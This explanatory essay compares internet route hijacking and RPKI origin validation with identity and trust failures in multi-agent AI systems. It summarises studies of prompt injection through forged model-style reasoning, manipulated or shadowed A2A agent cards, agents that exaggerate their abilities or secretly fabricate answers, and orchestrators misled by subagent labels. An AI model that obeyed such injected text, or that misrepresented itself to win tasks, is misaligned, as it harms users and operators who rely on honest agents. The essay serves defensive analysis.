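A router can identify the connection an update came through, but an agent often has less evidence of who sent a message. The survey *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) finds that agent systems often establish identity through conversational context and role descriptions, and that messages between agents typically lack cryptographic authentication. A name such as "Chris" then reaches the model only as text in its context, so the name alone doesn't show whether the sender is Chris.

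Markers separate the developer's text from the user's and a tool's, and outsiders normally cannot write them. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that outsiders can still imitate the style of the text that usually follows each marker. The researchers put identical web text under each marker and trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity which marker was present. When they then tested text written like the model's own reasoning, the classifier identified it as reasoning with an average probability of 85%, even when it was marked as the user's.

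Confusion about who is speaking affects what agents do. Ye and colleagues asked agents to summarise a web page that contained a hidden order to upload a secret file. The order alone worked in at most 2% of attempts on every model but one, where it worked in 26%. When the researchers added forged reasoning in the model's own style, the order worked in 56% to 70% of attempts. In a related test on harmful chat requests, rewording the forged reasoning to remove that style while keeping the same argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

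Developers train models to give more weight to text under certain markers, so software that mistakenly puts an outsider's text under one of them increases that text's influence on the model, as *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out.

### Training models to rank their sources

The usual remedy within the model is an instruction hierarchy, which determines whose instruction the model should follow when two conflict. In the version Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024, the developer's system message outranks the user's messages, which outrank tool outputs. Developers train the model on examples of these conflicts and reward it for following the higher-ranking source. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the original three levels to five.

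Current models resist many crude attacks. The hidden order in Ye and colleagues' test mostly failed when used alone, and Wang and Mannby found that explicit instructions to automated readers failed wherever they tried them. The models may be recognising the source of the text, or only the familiar wording of an attack. Ye and colleagues favour the second explanation because skilled human testers still routinely defeat models that score almost perfectly on standard tests.

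Results also vary widely between models. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) planted malicious content in material that agents read during legal work. The attacks succeeded 66.2% of the time against GPT-5.2 and 9.5% against Claude Opus 4.6, but the two models ran in different agent software.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested the ranking by moving the same instruction between sources. In one example, the developer, a configuration file, the user, a tool and a saved note each asked for a different capitalization style. The model Qwen3-8B followed the tool, which the hierarchy ranks below the user and the developer. The study covered 14 models with publicly available weights and almost 1.9 million replies. When a policy at the start of the system message conflicted with later instructions, every Qwen model usually followed the later instructions.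 OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which were trained on the hierarchy, usually followed the policy when they acted on it at all.

When the task was to choose a tool or write a file, every model followed the policy less often when it came first in the real system message than when the same text came first in a user message with a label naming the operator as its source. The difference ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. When two sources disagreed, the models mentioned the conflict in at most 2.9% of replies. These conflicts were harmless and involved no attacker, and the study did not include the leading commercial models. But *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites evaluations in which the instruction hierarchy was brittle in proprietary models too.

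Even a model that ranked its sources perfectly could be deceived, because the hierarchy applies to instructions and many false messages contain none. Under the hierarchy, a model should never obey text from a tool but should use it as information. The procurement agent's false report of the director's approval is information, so the hierarchy would not stop the accounts agent from paying.

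## Can an AI agent attract work through false claims about itself?

An agent can attract work by describing itself, much as AS64511 attracted traffic by announcing a prefix. An orchestrator may have to choose among agents it has never used, relying mostly on descriptions their owners wrote. An owner who can guess how the orchestrator chooses can write a description that makes the agent more likely to be picked. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) compares forged descriptions in agent discovery to BGP hijacking and points out that Google's A2A protocol has no central check on them.

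### How an orchestrator finds an agent

Google released A2A in April 2025, and more than 150 organisations now support it, according to Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers. Suppose an orchestrator needs a contract translated and has no translator on its team. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, describe five steps:

1. The orchestrator obtains the addresses of possible providers. A2A does not settle where they come from. A user can supply them, an operator can configure them, or the orchestrator can look in a registry.
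2. It requests each provider's agent card, which sits at the same standard path on every provider's domain.
3. Software puts the card's free text into the orchestrator's context.
4. The orchestrator decides from this text whether to use the agent.
5. It sends the task to the network address on the card, and the agent returns the result.

No human has to review the card. It has up to 14 fields, eight of them required. Most have a fixed format, but the name, description and list of skills are ordinary prose. Each skill has its own description and can include sample requests. Ghumare tells developers that the samples are "closer to product copy than to documentation", because an orchestrator reads the skills when it decides where to send work.

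A2A does not define what skill names mean, so any agent can list "legal translation". Ghumare notes that someone still has to match tasks to agents, either by asking a model or by writing a routing table by hand. The orchestrator cannot check an agent's card against its model, tools or instructions, because the protocol keeps those private.

An owner can sign a card so that others can detect changes to it, but a valid signature would not show that the translator can translate. A2A does not require signing. In the agent framework AG2, developers have to turn on card signing and signature checking separately, according to AG2's *Card Signing*.

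In the month of A2A's release, *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (Habler, Huang and colleagues, 2025) warned that an attacker could hijack tasks by putting a forged agent card on a malicious domain. In a variant called shadowing, the attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the network address, so the work goes to the attacker. An attacker who breaks into a genuine provider's domain can replace the card there and exploit any trust the provider has earned.

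A forged card spreads less easily than a false route, because nobody passes it on automatically. It stays on its domain until an orchestrator fetches it, so the attacker also has to get its address into a registry, a configuration file or a user's request.

### When the highest claim wins

The simplest way to choose an agent is to ask each one for a quality score and pick the highest. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026) simulated this with ten agents whose true quality ranged from 0.45 to 0.95. Seven reported their quality almost exactly. The other three overstated theirs by 0.35 to 0.45, which gave them the highest scores, so they got all the work. The average quality of the results was 0.55, compared with 0.68 with random selection.

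Self-reported scores are not always so harmful. Prakash varied the number of agents, the share that exaggerated and the size of the exaggeration. Choosing by claimed quality did worse than choosing at random in 10 of the 36 combinations, most of which had many agents exaggerating by a lot. When exaggeration was rare or slight, using the scores could still be better than choosing at random.

Choosing by verified scores gave an average quality of 0.95, but the simulation used each agent's true quality as its verified score, and a real verifier would make mistakes. Prakash also ran a small test with Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku and a version of Haiku limited to one or two sentences per answer. The limited version claimed the highest quality and was chosen for all ten tasks. Its answers averaged 8.90 out of 10, against 9.30 for random choice. Always choosing Sonnet, which had the highest verified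 score, also gave 9.30, so verification did no better than random choice in this test.

### The public cards

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues searched 36.1 million domains for agent cards and found 310 valid ones, or about one for every 116,000 domains, so there are still very few public A2A agents. The count probably misses some, because the search covered registered domains and a company may put its agent on a subdomain or keep it inside a private network. Companies can also find agents through commercial marketplaces, which Google Cloud and Oracle offered by 2025.

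Two people read all 310 cards and judged whether the text was trustworthy. They agreed on 300 and, after discussing the other ten, classed 282 cards as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. They did not test whether the agents could do what their cards described, so a well-written false claim would have counted as benign. The study does not report how many of the cards were signed.

The malicious card belonged to an agent called Einstein, which analyses cryptocurrency. Its description included claims of 94.7% accuracy and unmatched features, along with the statement that "Einstein should be the top recommendation" for tools of this kind. A person would probably read this as ordinary advertising, but it can work as an instruction to a model that has to recommend a tool.

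From these cards and earlier research, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues drew up a list of ten manipulations:

| Aim | Manipulations |
|---|---|
| To win the selection | Instructions to the orchestrator; exaggerated or unsupported claims; instructions to an automated safety checker |
| To misstate what the agent does | Misleading skills; skills that look harmless singly but are dangerous together; skills unrelated to the agent's stated purpose |
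| To avoid detection | Look-alike characters; large amounts of irrelevant text; deceptive addresses; missing or contradictory fields |

They then asked nine language models to classify cards as benign, suspicious or malicious. The set included the 310 real cards and 260 artificial ones that each contained one of the ten manipulations.

| Judge | Artificial attacks detected | Suspicious or malicious real cards detected | Benign real cards wrongly flagged |
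|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 89.3% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 86.5% | 100% | 28.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.9% | 100% | 45.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.5% | 96.4% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73.8% | 85.7% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.8% | 82.1% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | 63.5% | 96.4% | 44.0% |
| Phi-4 | 42.7% | 100% | 46.5% |
| Mistral Nemo | 25.8% | 96.4% | 14.9% |

The scoring was stricter for the artificial cards. A judge got no credit for labeling a malicious artificial card "suspicious", whereas either "suspicious" or "malicious" counted for a real card. This may explain part of the gap between Mistral Nemo's two detection rates.

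False alarms matter because most real cards are harmless. GPT-5.5 flagged 39 of the 310 cards, and 14 of those were benign. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught every bad card, but an operator who relied on it would have rejected almost half of the honest agents.

Exaggerated claims were among the hardest manipulations to detect. GPT-5.5 caught 86% of the artificial cards that used them, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 57%, and Phi-4 and Mistral Nemo caught 17% each. Direct instructions to the orchestrator were easier for every judge to detect. Honest owners also praise their agents, so a judge that cannot test an agent has little basis for telling honest praise from deception.

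The best results came from a further test, in which the researchers inserted each of the ten manipulations into 60 benign real cards. GPT-5.5 detected 97.0% of the 600 altered cards and wrongly flagged only one of the originals. However, several judges raised far fewer false alarms on these 60 originals than on the full set of benign cards. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly flagged 15% of the 60, compared with 45.7% of the full set. The researchers had picked the 60 at random from that set, and chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference, so the false-alarm rates are uncertain.

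None of these tests measured whether a manipulated card would win work from an orchestrator. They may also understate how widely the problem applies. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues expect eight of the ten manipulations to work unchanged in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), through which agents find and use tools, because models read tool descriptions the same way they read cards.

### Near-copies and hidden behaviour

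*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could pick out a genuine card from a group of near-copies. Each copy differed from the original in one detail, such as a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one, an extra ending on its network address or a version number one step higher. Five models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 4, failed to choose the genuine card in about 82% of trials.

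Each group had about ten cards, so a model choosing at random would have failed about 90% of the time. The result therefore shows that the models could barely tell the cards apart, not that they preferred the forgeries. The basic prompt asked only for an agent that could do the task, and every copy appeared able to. Some differences, such as a higher version number, were also weak evidence of forgery, since an honest owner raises the number after every update.

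Adding copies made the attack more effective. The models failed in 76% of trials with three copies, 87% with five and 95% with seven, while random choice would have failed in 75%, 83% and 88%. An attacker who cannot write a better card than the genuine one can publish more copies instead, unless the registry limits or checks its listings.

A harmful agent can also have a harmless card. Li and colleagues placed one such agent in each of three teams that handled travel, healthcare and finance tasks and were built from A2A's official sample code. Its card listed only ordinary skills, so checking the card would not have helped, but its instructions told it to invent its answers. The teams never detected it, although the same instructions told it to label its output as fabricated. Their scores on ordinary tasks fell from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel, from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare and from 0.962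 to 0.749 in finance. The host and remote agents in these teams ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since surpassed.

### Labels that decide who gets the work

Orchestrators may also rely on labels when they choose among subagents on their own teams. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces TrustFork, a benchmark that measures how much the label matters. Its 1,890 tasks are based on 30 dangerous situations, such as a web page with hidden instructions or a backup tool that steals data.

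In every task, an orchestrator had four subagents and could change files only by authorising one of them to do so. Three subagents served the user. The fourth had a private goal that made it dangerous. Depending on the task, it ignored risks, followed the attacker's instructions or tried to gain control of important work. Each subagent had a label, which could give its model, its tier (top-level or cheaper) or whether it belonged to the orchestrator's model family. In some tasks the labels were false, and in others the researchers hid them from the orchestrator.

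Mao and colleagues ran the tasks on 16 systems, each pairing one of eight orchestrator models with one of three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools and subagents). They obtained 27,826 valid runs.

The family label had the largest effect. Across the eight systems that used the OpenCode harness, the orchestrator got the dangerous subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were true and in 74.6% when they were reversed. Orchestrators tended to favour their own family. In mixed-family teams, the subagent from the orchestrator's family received a share of the tasks about 20 percentage points above an equal split.

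In one run, a user asked for more disk space and suggested a cleaning tool that in fact deleted every cache directory. The labels were reversed, so a subagent from another family appeared to be from the orchestrator's own. The orchestrator let this mislabeled subagent run the tool, while the subagent that was actually from its family only inspected the script. Another subagent checked the work after the files were deleted.

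Reversing the labels changed the final action less than it changed which responses the orchestrator obtained. The dangerous subagent's response determined what the team did in 25.3% of tasks with reversed family labels and in 18.1% with true labels. Mao and colleagues attribute these shifts to the labels. But in the paired examples they print, the set of models behind the subagents also changed, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

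When another subagent contradicted the dangerous response, the orchestrator still followed the dangerous one in 72.0% of cases on average across the 16 systems, with rates ranging from 48.0% to 100%. Mao and colleagues count only 760 runs in which the dangerous subagent kept control after a contradiction, a small part of the experiment. The rate is also a poor measure of the damage done. Two Kimi models had the highest rates under OpenCode, at 92.0% and 100%, but their runs ended with the least harm.

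Corrections worked better when they took effect early and when they came from a different model family. In tasks where all four subagents responded and one contradicted another, the risk spread in 13.4% of cases if the orchestrator changed course before its first action, and in 56.5% if it did so afterwards. The orchestrator still favored the dangerous response in 3.3% of cases after a correction from a different model family, compared with 24.0% after one from the same family.

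### Three defences

Mao and colleagues tried three defences on one orchestrator model, Minimax-M3. They hid the labels, proved to the orchestrator that the labels were genuine (attestation), or required a check before any subagent changed a file. The table shows how much harm remained at the end of a task, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Defence | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
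| Hidden labels | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 |
| Attested labels | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| Check before action | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

Attesting the labels increased the final harm under all three harnesses, although the increase under OpenClaw was negligible. Mao and colleagues suggest that proof makes a label more persuasive. The proof covered only the subagent's identity, so the orchestrator learned nothing from it about the private goal in the subagent's instructions that made it dangerous.

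This is consistent with Prakash's simulation, where verified scores worked well, because the two experiments verified different things. Prakash's scores measured how well an agent did the work, whereas the attested labels in TrustFork established only which model it was. A signature on an agent card is closer to the attested label, since it ties the card to its publisher but does not test the translator's ability.

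Hiding the labels helped most consistently across the study's wider set of measures, which also covered missed risks, poor checking and failure to respond to new evidence. It improved 20 of 24 results, but final harm rose slightly under two harnesses. Tasks also took longer, most of all under OpenCode, where the average time rose from 153 to 270 seconds.

Requiring a check improved six of eight measures under OpenCode and Pi but only two under OpenClaw. OpenClaw often failed to return the subagents' responses to the orchestrator, which received a safer response in only 20.0% of tasks. A check is of little use if the orchestrator never receives the evidence that would change its decision. No defence reduced final harm under every harness, and the test covered only one model, so others may respond differently.

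### Fixed rules and learned preferences

Routers follow a published rule, so the operator of AS64511 knows before announcing a /24 that it will beat the /16 in every network that accepts it. Someone writing an agent card cannot predict its effect as reliably. In TrustFork, reversing the family labels gave the dangerous subagent more work in every OpenCode system, but reversing the tier labels gave it more work in some and less in others. Wording that attracts work from one model may fail with another, or with a later version of the same model.

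This makes an attack on agents less predictable, but not necessarily difficult. Many orchestrators run on models that anyone can rent, so an attacker can test hundreds of descriptions in private and publish the one that works best. A network operator, by contrast, can only test a false route on the real internet by announcing it where others can see it.

The uncertainty also makes it harder for honest agents to respond. When Pakistan Telecom's /24 took YouTube's traffic, YouTube's engineers could work out that /25 announcements would win it back. A good translation agent that loses work to a competitor that exaggerates its abilities has no such rule to use. It could exaggerate too, or even make false claims about its competitor, but that would make the cards even less useful to anyone choosing an agent.

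An operator can avoid most of this by using a fixed table of approved agents instead of letting the model choose. The description on an agent's card then no longer affects who gets the work, but the orchestrator can no longer find an agent nobody has approved. Prakash's proposed protocol also lets an orchestrator choose an agent by the quality of its recent work instead of its own claims. That would stop a bad translator from winning work indefinitely on its description, but a new agent has no record, so somebody has to give it a first task on other grounds.

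## How does route origin validation work?

Network operators have kept something similar to a table of approved agents since the 1990s, when they set up Internet Routing Registries. In these public databases, a network can record the prefixes it intends to announce and the AS number it will use. A provider can turn a customer's entries into a filter for that customer's announcements.

Such a filter fails if the entries are wrong. Many registries accepted entries without checking that the person making them held the addresses, so an attacker could register a false route before announcing it. The entries also carried no signature from the holder that other networks could verify. Many entries went out of date because a company that gave up a block or changed providers had little reason to delete its old entry, and filters kept accepting routes that nobody should have announced. Other holders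 never registered their routes, so a strict filter would also block genuine ones.

*BGP Prefix Origin Validation* (Mohapatra, Scudder and colleagues, 2013) specifies a check that operators now use, called route origin validation (ROV). A router compares each route with a list of which AS may originate which prefix. The list could come from a routing registry, but Mohapatra and colleagues warn that the security of the check depends on the database behind it. In practice, the list comes from the RPKI, where software can trace every record back to the holder of the addresses.

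### How a holder signs a record

The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) allocates large blocks of addresses to five regional registries. The registries allocate smaller blocks to national registries, internet providers and other organisations, and a provider may pass part of its block to a customer. *An Infrastructure to Support Secure Internet Routing* (Lepinski and Kent, 2012) describes how RPKI certificates follow the same chain. Each certificate ties a block of addresses to the recipient's public key, and the recipient can then certify parts of that block for others.

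Suppose the operator of AS64500 received 10.20.0.0/16 from a regional registry and wants other networks to know that only AS64500 may originate it.

1. The registry signs a certificate that ties 10.20.0.0/16 to the operator's public key.
2. The operator writes a ROA with one AS number and one or more prefixes. It signs the ROA with a new key that it uses only once, and issues a certificate for that key. Revoking this certificate later cancels the ROA.
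3. The operator publishes the ROA in a repository. Most holders leave this to their registry. In December 2025 Müller-Brus, Bruder and colleagues (2025), in *A first look at common RPKI publication practices*, counted 100 repositories, but the regional registries distributed about 91% of all the authorisations.
4. Other networks run software that downloads the ROAs and checks their signatures back to a trust anchor, usually one of the regional registries. The software also checks that the prefixes in each ROA lie within the addresses on its certificate. If one prefix does not, it rejects the whole ROA.
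5. The software reduces each ROA to a list of entries and sends them to the network's routers. An entry contains a prefix, a maximum length and an AS number. One ROA can produce a very long list: Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* describes one that expanded to 19,975 entries in July 2026.

The certificates do not identify the holder. A registry that certified names would have to verify each organisation's right to its name and might be liable for mistakes, so Lepinski and Kent recommend subject names that reveal nothing about the organisation. The RPKI therefore provides "authorization but not authentication" (Snijders, 2024, *A Profile for Route Origin Authorizations (ROAs)*).

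The optional maximum length lets a holder authorise smaller blocks without listing them all. If the ROA for 10.20.0.0/16 had a maximum length of 24, AS64500 could originate the /16 and any block inside it down to a /24, a total of 511 possible prefixes. With a maximum length of 16, or none, AS64500 could originate only the /16. Gilad, Goldberg and colleagues recommend avoiding the field except in specific cases, because an attacker could forge the origin and announce any of the extra prefixes it permits.

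### The three results

Take a route whose prefix has length *n* and whose path ends in the AS number *o*. Take also an entry whose prefix has length *p*, with maximum length *m* and AS number *a*. Mohapatra and colleagues define two relations between them:

- The entry *covers* the route if *p* ≤ *n* and the two prefixes share their first *p* bits. The route's prefix is then the same as the entry's or lies inside it.
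- The entry *matches* the route if it covers it and, in addition, *n* ≤ *m* and *o* = *a*.

The router compares the route with all its entries and marks it **Valid** if at least one entry matches it, **Invalid** if at least one entry covers it but none matches, and **NotFound** if no entry covers it.

Here are the results for four routes when AS64500's operator has published a ROA for 10.20.0.0/16 with a maximum length of 16. There is no ROA for 10.40.0.0/16.

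| Route | Covered? | Within maximum length? | Authorised origin? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.20.0.0/16 from AS64500 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Valid |
| 10.20.30.0/24 from AS64500 | Yes | No | Yes | Invalid |
| 10.20.30.0/24 from AS64511 | Yes | No | No | Invalid |
| 10.40.0.0/16 from AS64511 | No | – | – | NotFound |

AS64511's false /24 announcement is Invalid, but the same announcement from the rightful holder, AS64500, would be Invalid too. If AS64500's operator wants to announce that block separately, it has to publish another ROA for it. The two ROAs do not conflict, because a route needs to match only one of them.

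The same applies to the customer in Fuller and Li's example, who kept part of its old provider's block after switching providers. A ROA naming the new provider's AS would record that arrangement. Without it, the customer's route would become Invalid as soon as the old provider signed a ROA for the surrounding block. Bush (2014), in *Origin Validation Operation Based on the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI)*, therefore tells providers to make sure such customers have ROAs before signing one for the larger block.

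A route to a larger block, such as 10.20.0.0/15 from AS64511, would be NotFound, since the entry for the /16 does not cover it. This route would do little harm to AS64500, because a router that has both routes uses the /16, which is the longer match.

The result has no effect on routing until an operator decides how to use it. Mohapatra and colleagues forbid routers to exclude an Invalid route unless the operator has configured them to. A cautious operator might keep Invalid routes but give them the lowest preference. Bush warns that this is often no better than treating them as Valid, because routers forward traffic along the most specific matching route, whatever its preference. The router therefore has to reject AS64511's /24 to stop the diversion.

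### Checking outside the announcement

With ROV, AS64500 sends the same update as before, and AS64502 gets the evidence separately, through the repositories. AS64502 can therefore check the origin even if AS64501, which passed the route on, has never used the RPKI. The sender of a false route cannot change the evidence by changing the announcement.

This also made ROV easier to introduce. BGP did not have to change, and networks could adopt the check one at a time. Separate software does the cryptographic work, and Bush notes that ROV was designed to run on existing routers without significant hardware upgrades and that only the routers at a network's borders need it.

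The drawback is that the evidence may be late, missing or different between routers. In *Measuring propagation time of RPKI validity changes on the dataplane*, Männel timed how long traffic took to respond to changes in ROAs between November 2025 and January 2026. When a change meant that a route was no longer Invalid, half of the vantage points had a median delay of 12 minutes in networks with one provider and 9 minutes in networks with several. Such delays matter in an emergency. YouTube's engineers fought the 2008 hijack by announcing smaller blocks, but a holder whose ROAs permit only the larger block would now have to publish new ROAs and wait for them to take effect before doing the same.

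Evidence kept separate from route announcements also needs protection. The router receives an unsigned list, so the software that sends the list and the connection between them must both be secure. The software also needs working routes to the repositories that publish ROAs. Müller-Brus and colleagues found that 40 of the 90 repositories they could examine published at least some of the ROAs for their own servers' addresses. A mistake in one of those ROAs could make the repository unreachable, so the software would have trouble fetching the correction.

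### Accepting routes that have no record

Operators normally accept NotFound routes. Bush recommended this in 2014 because he expected many prefixes to lack ROAs for a long time. The first networks to reject every route without a ROA would have lost contact with most of the internet. Accepting NotFound routes let networks begin rejecting Invalid ones without waiting for every prefix holder to sign a ROA.

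It also limits the damage when the system fails. If a repository is unreachable for so long that its ROAs expire, the affected routes usually become NotFound and continue to work. But Müller-Brus and colleagues point out that if two ROAs name different ASes for the same prefix and one expires, the other still covers the prefix, so a genuine route from the AS whose ROA expired can become Invalid.

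ROV does not protect addresses without a ROA. AS64511's claim to 10.40.0.0/16 and the rightful holder's claim are both NotFound, and networks treat NotFound routes much like Valid ones. IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026) reports that on 28 September 2026, a typical Valid prefix was visible to 596 of the routers that supply data to two public collections of routes, and a typical prefix with no ROA was visible to 595.

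Protection therefore requires holders to publish ROAs and other networks to reject routes that conflict with those ROAs, as Gouda, Fontugne and Testart (2025) explain in *ru-RPKI-ready*.

### What a result means

A Valid result means that, according to the router's records, the certified holder of the addresses has authorised the AS at the end of the path to originate a prefix of this length. It partly answers the third of the four questions about a claim, whether the speaker may decide this.

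Route origin validation does not establish that the authorised AS sent the announcement. The origin in a BGP update is unsigned, so AS64511 could forge it, as the attackers who diverted Bitcoin miners did. The rest of the path could also be false. Even if the path is accurate, a network on it may have had no right to pass the route on, as in the MainOne leak. Packets may also take a different path from the one in the announcement, or never arrive. Mohapatra and colleagues therefore regard the system more as protection against misconfiguration than as security in the strong sense.

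An Invalid result is weak evidence of an attack. The Internet Society's *Demystifying RPKI-Invalid Prefixes* attributes more than 96% of Invalid IPv4 prefixes to misconfigurations, such as a holder announcing a smaller block than its ROA allows. Rejecting these routes can cut off legitimate services, and 3.1% of the Invalid prefixes in the study were unreachable from at least one vantage point.

A network that rejects an Invalid route can often reach the same destination by another route. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Next Hop*, examined 3,838 Invalid IPv6 prefixes on 30 June 2026. For 2,562 of them, the same AS also announced a larger block that was not Invalid, so networks that rejected the smaller block could still send traffic to that AS, though perhaps by a slower path.

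### How far Invalid routes spread

In IPinfo's September count, a typical Invalid prefix was visible to two routers, compared with 596 for a Valid one. This gap probably overstates the effect of ROV, because some Invalid routes may never have been meant to leave one network. *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory and Snijders, 2024) therefore excluded routes visible at fewer than ten vantage points. The remaining Invalid routes reached an average of 82.5 vantage points at the start of 2022 and 62.5 in April 2024. Test routes that engineers deliberately made Invalid showed a similar decline and spread much less than the control routes announced alongside them.

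Tian and colleagues have better evidence that rejection is the cause. Between April and July 2026, they ran 169.5 million traceroutes, which list the routers that packets pass through on the way to a destination. During that time, 25 prefixes changed from Invalid to Valid, and they repeated their earlier traceroutes from the same starting points to the same addresses. Of the 35,864 traceroutes whose direction had been unclear, often because they stopped early, 91.3% now headed towards the origin. The change in status is the most likely explanation, since the starting points and destinations had not changed.

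One carrier's policy can have a large effect. Angola Cables, which carries traffic for other networks around the world, appears to have tightened its checks in late April 2026. Tian and colleagues tracked 438 Invalid prefixes that their origins kept announcing. Before the change, an average of 45.4% of the prefixes observed through Angola Cables had some traffic going to an Invalid origin. The share fell to 20.1% the next day and averaged 5.0% after 6 May.

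A June 2026 incident tested ROV against a false route much like Pakistan Telecom's. India ordered a block on the messaging app Telegram, and the Indian carrier Rcom announced Telegram's addresses to attract the traffic and discard it, but the routes leaked abroad. Telegram had published ROAs, and *When Local Blocks Go Global* (Madory, 2026) reports that the false route to one of its main address blocks reached only 1.6% of the monitored sources. A small part of Telegram's worldwide traffic still went to Rcom. Bhatia (2026), in *Telegram prefixes hijack by Rcom AS18101*, blames two of Rcom's upstream carriers, FLAG and Tata Communications, for not rejecting Invalid routes.

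ROV may not account for all of the contrast with YouTube's outage in 2008. Pakistan Telecom's route was more specific than YouTube's, so networks that accepted it used it under the longest-match rule. Rcom's route was for the same /22 that Telegram announced, so some networks would have preferred Telegram's route even without ROV.

A network that rejects a false route can still lose traffic to it. Suppose AS64502 rejects AS64511's /24 and sends a packet for 10.20.30.7 along the route to the /16. If a later network on that path has accepted the /24, it will send the packet to AS64511. Tian and colleagues observed this with three prefixes where a provider had announced an Invalid block inside its own customer's Valid one. In one case, 259 networks in the public data had the Valid route and only 55 had the Invalid one. Yet 53.3% to 64.7% of traceroutes for each of the three prefixes went towards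 the Invalid origin. A major carrier, Telecom Italia Sparkle, had accepted both routes and followed the longer prefix. These were probably not attacks, but a hijacker could benefit in the same way. A false route can therefore attract much more traffic than the number of networks that have it would suggest.

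## How could an AI agent check that an instruction has an authorised source?

A ROA lets a router check who may originate a prefix without relying on the network that passed the route on. An accounts agent could use a similar record for payments. The record would have to list who may make which claims about which subjects, and the agent's software would have to reliably identify who made a claim.

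### A record of who may approve what

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, give a rule that comes close to a ROA. They split a claim into four parts: the speaker *s*, the subject *u*, the predicate *p* (the kind of thing the speaker asserts) and the value *v* that the speaker gives it. For each predicate, a platform names a set of parties, AUTHORITY(*p*), who may make that kind of claim about others. A claim is admissible if

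*s* = *u* or *s* ∈ AUTHORITY(*p*).

A speaker may therefore make any claim about itself, but must be in AUTHORITY(*p*) to make one about anyone else. The condition does not include the value *v*, so the rule tests only whether the speaker has standing to make the claim, and a false claim gets the same result as a true one.

For the $10,000 payment, the company should choose its account as the subject, so that only people the company has named can approve a payment from it. If the subject were the speaker's own decision, anyone could satisfy the first half of the rule by saying "I approve this payment".

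Suppose the company signs a record stating that the finance director may approve payments to a particular supplier of up to $10,000 each. The supplier takes the place of the prefix, the director's key takes the place of the AS number, and the $10,000 limit does the job of the maximum length. The three results of route origin validation then carry over:

| Request to the accounts agent | Result | Reason |
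|---|---|---|
| $10,000 to the supplier, with an approval signed by the director | Valid | Payee, amount and signer match the record |
| $10,000 to the supplier, with the procurement agent's word that the director approved | Invalid | The record does not name the procurement agent |
| $12,000 to the supplier, with an approval signed by the director | Invalid | The amount exceeds the limit |
| $10,000 to a different supplier, with an approval signed by the director | NotFound | No record covers this payee |

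The second row is the original example, and the check rejects it even if the director approved the payment. The procurement agent can fix this by forwarding the director's signed approval instead of describing it.

Unlike ROV, the payment check needs a signature on the approval itself, because otherwise the procurement agent could write the director's name on it. It also needs a stricter policy on NotFound results. Networks normally accept NotFound routes, but refusing a payment that has no supporting record usually only delays it until the company gets one.

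### Signed cards and signed requests

Three existing mechanisms supply parts of such a check.

| Mechanism | What the signature covers | Signer | Checker | What a valid signature proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed agent card (A2A) | The contents of the card | The card's publisher | The agent that fetches the card | The card has not changed since the holder of the key signed it |
| Signed web request | The target site, a validity period and any other parts the signer adds | The agent's provider | The website, or a proxy in front of it | The holder of a key published at a given web address signed those parts |
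| Payment mandate (AP2) | A payee, an amount and a payment method, or limits on them | The user, or an agent within limits the user signed | The provider of the payment credential, the card network and the payment processor | The signer authorised a payment on these terms |

The publisher of an agent card signs it so that other agents can detect changes. AG2 points out that an altered card could send calls to another host or drop a login requirement. The card is a JSON file, and the same JSON can be written with its fields in a different order or with different spacing, so the publisher converts it to a standard form before signing. An agent that fetches the card does the same conversion, obtains the public key and checks the signature.

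Ghumare stresses that the signature shows that the card has not been altered since it was signed, but not whether the orchestrator should trust the organisation behind the key. The signature's header can even contain the address for fetching the key. Changing the card's address in a shadowing attack invalidates the original signature, but the attacker can sign the forged card with another key and publish that key too. The orchestrator can detect the forgery only if it already knows which key the genuine publisher uses.

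A publisher's signature also doesn't make its claims about its own abilities more credible. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) proposes that outside issuers, such as companies or industry consortia, sign those claims and be able to revoke them. Under the standing rule, the issuer would belong to AUTHORITY(*p*), where *p* is a predicate such as "can translate contracts". The signed claim would be as reliable as the issuer's test of the translator.

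Websites often recognise an agent by its network address or by the name in its User-Agent header, which anyone can copy. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft internet standard, describes a replacement in which the agent signs each request with its provider's private key and includes the web address where the provider publishes the matching public keys. The website fetches the keys from that address and checks the signature.

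The website has to record which address each key came from. Otherwise an attacker could publish a key at one address, wait for the website to store it, then sign a request with it but give a respected company's address. The website would recognise the key and attribute the request to the company. The company could not detect this, because the website would never have contacted it.

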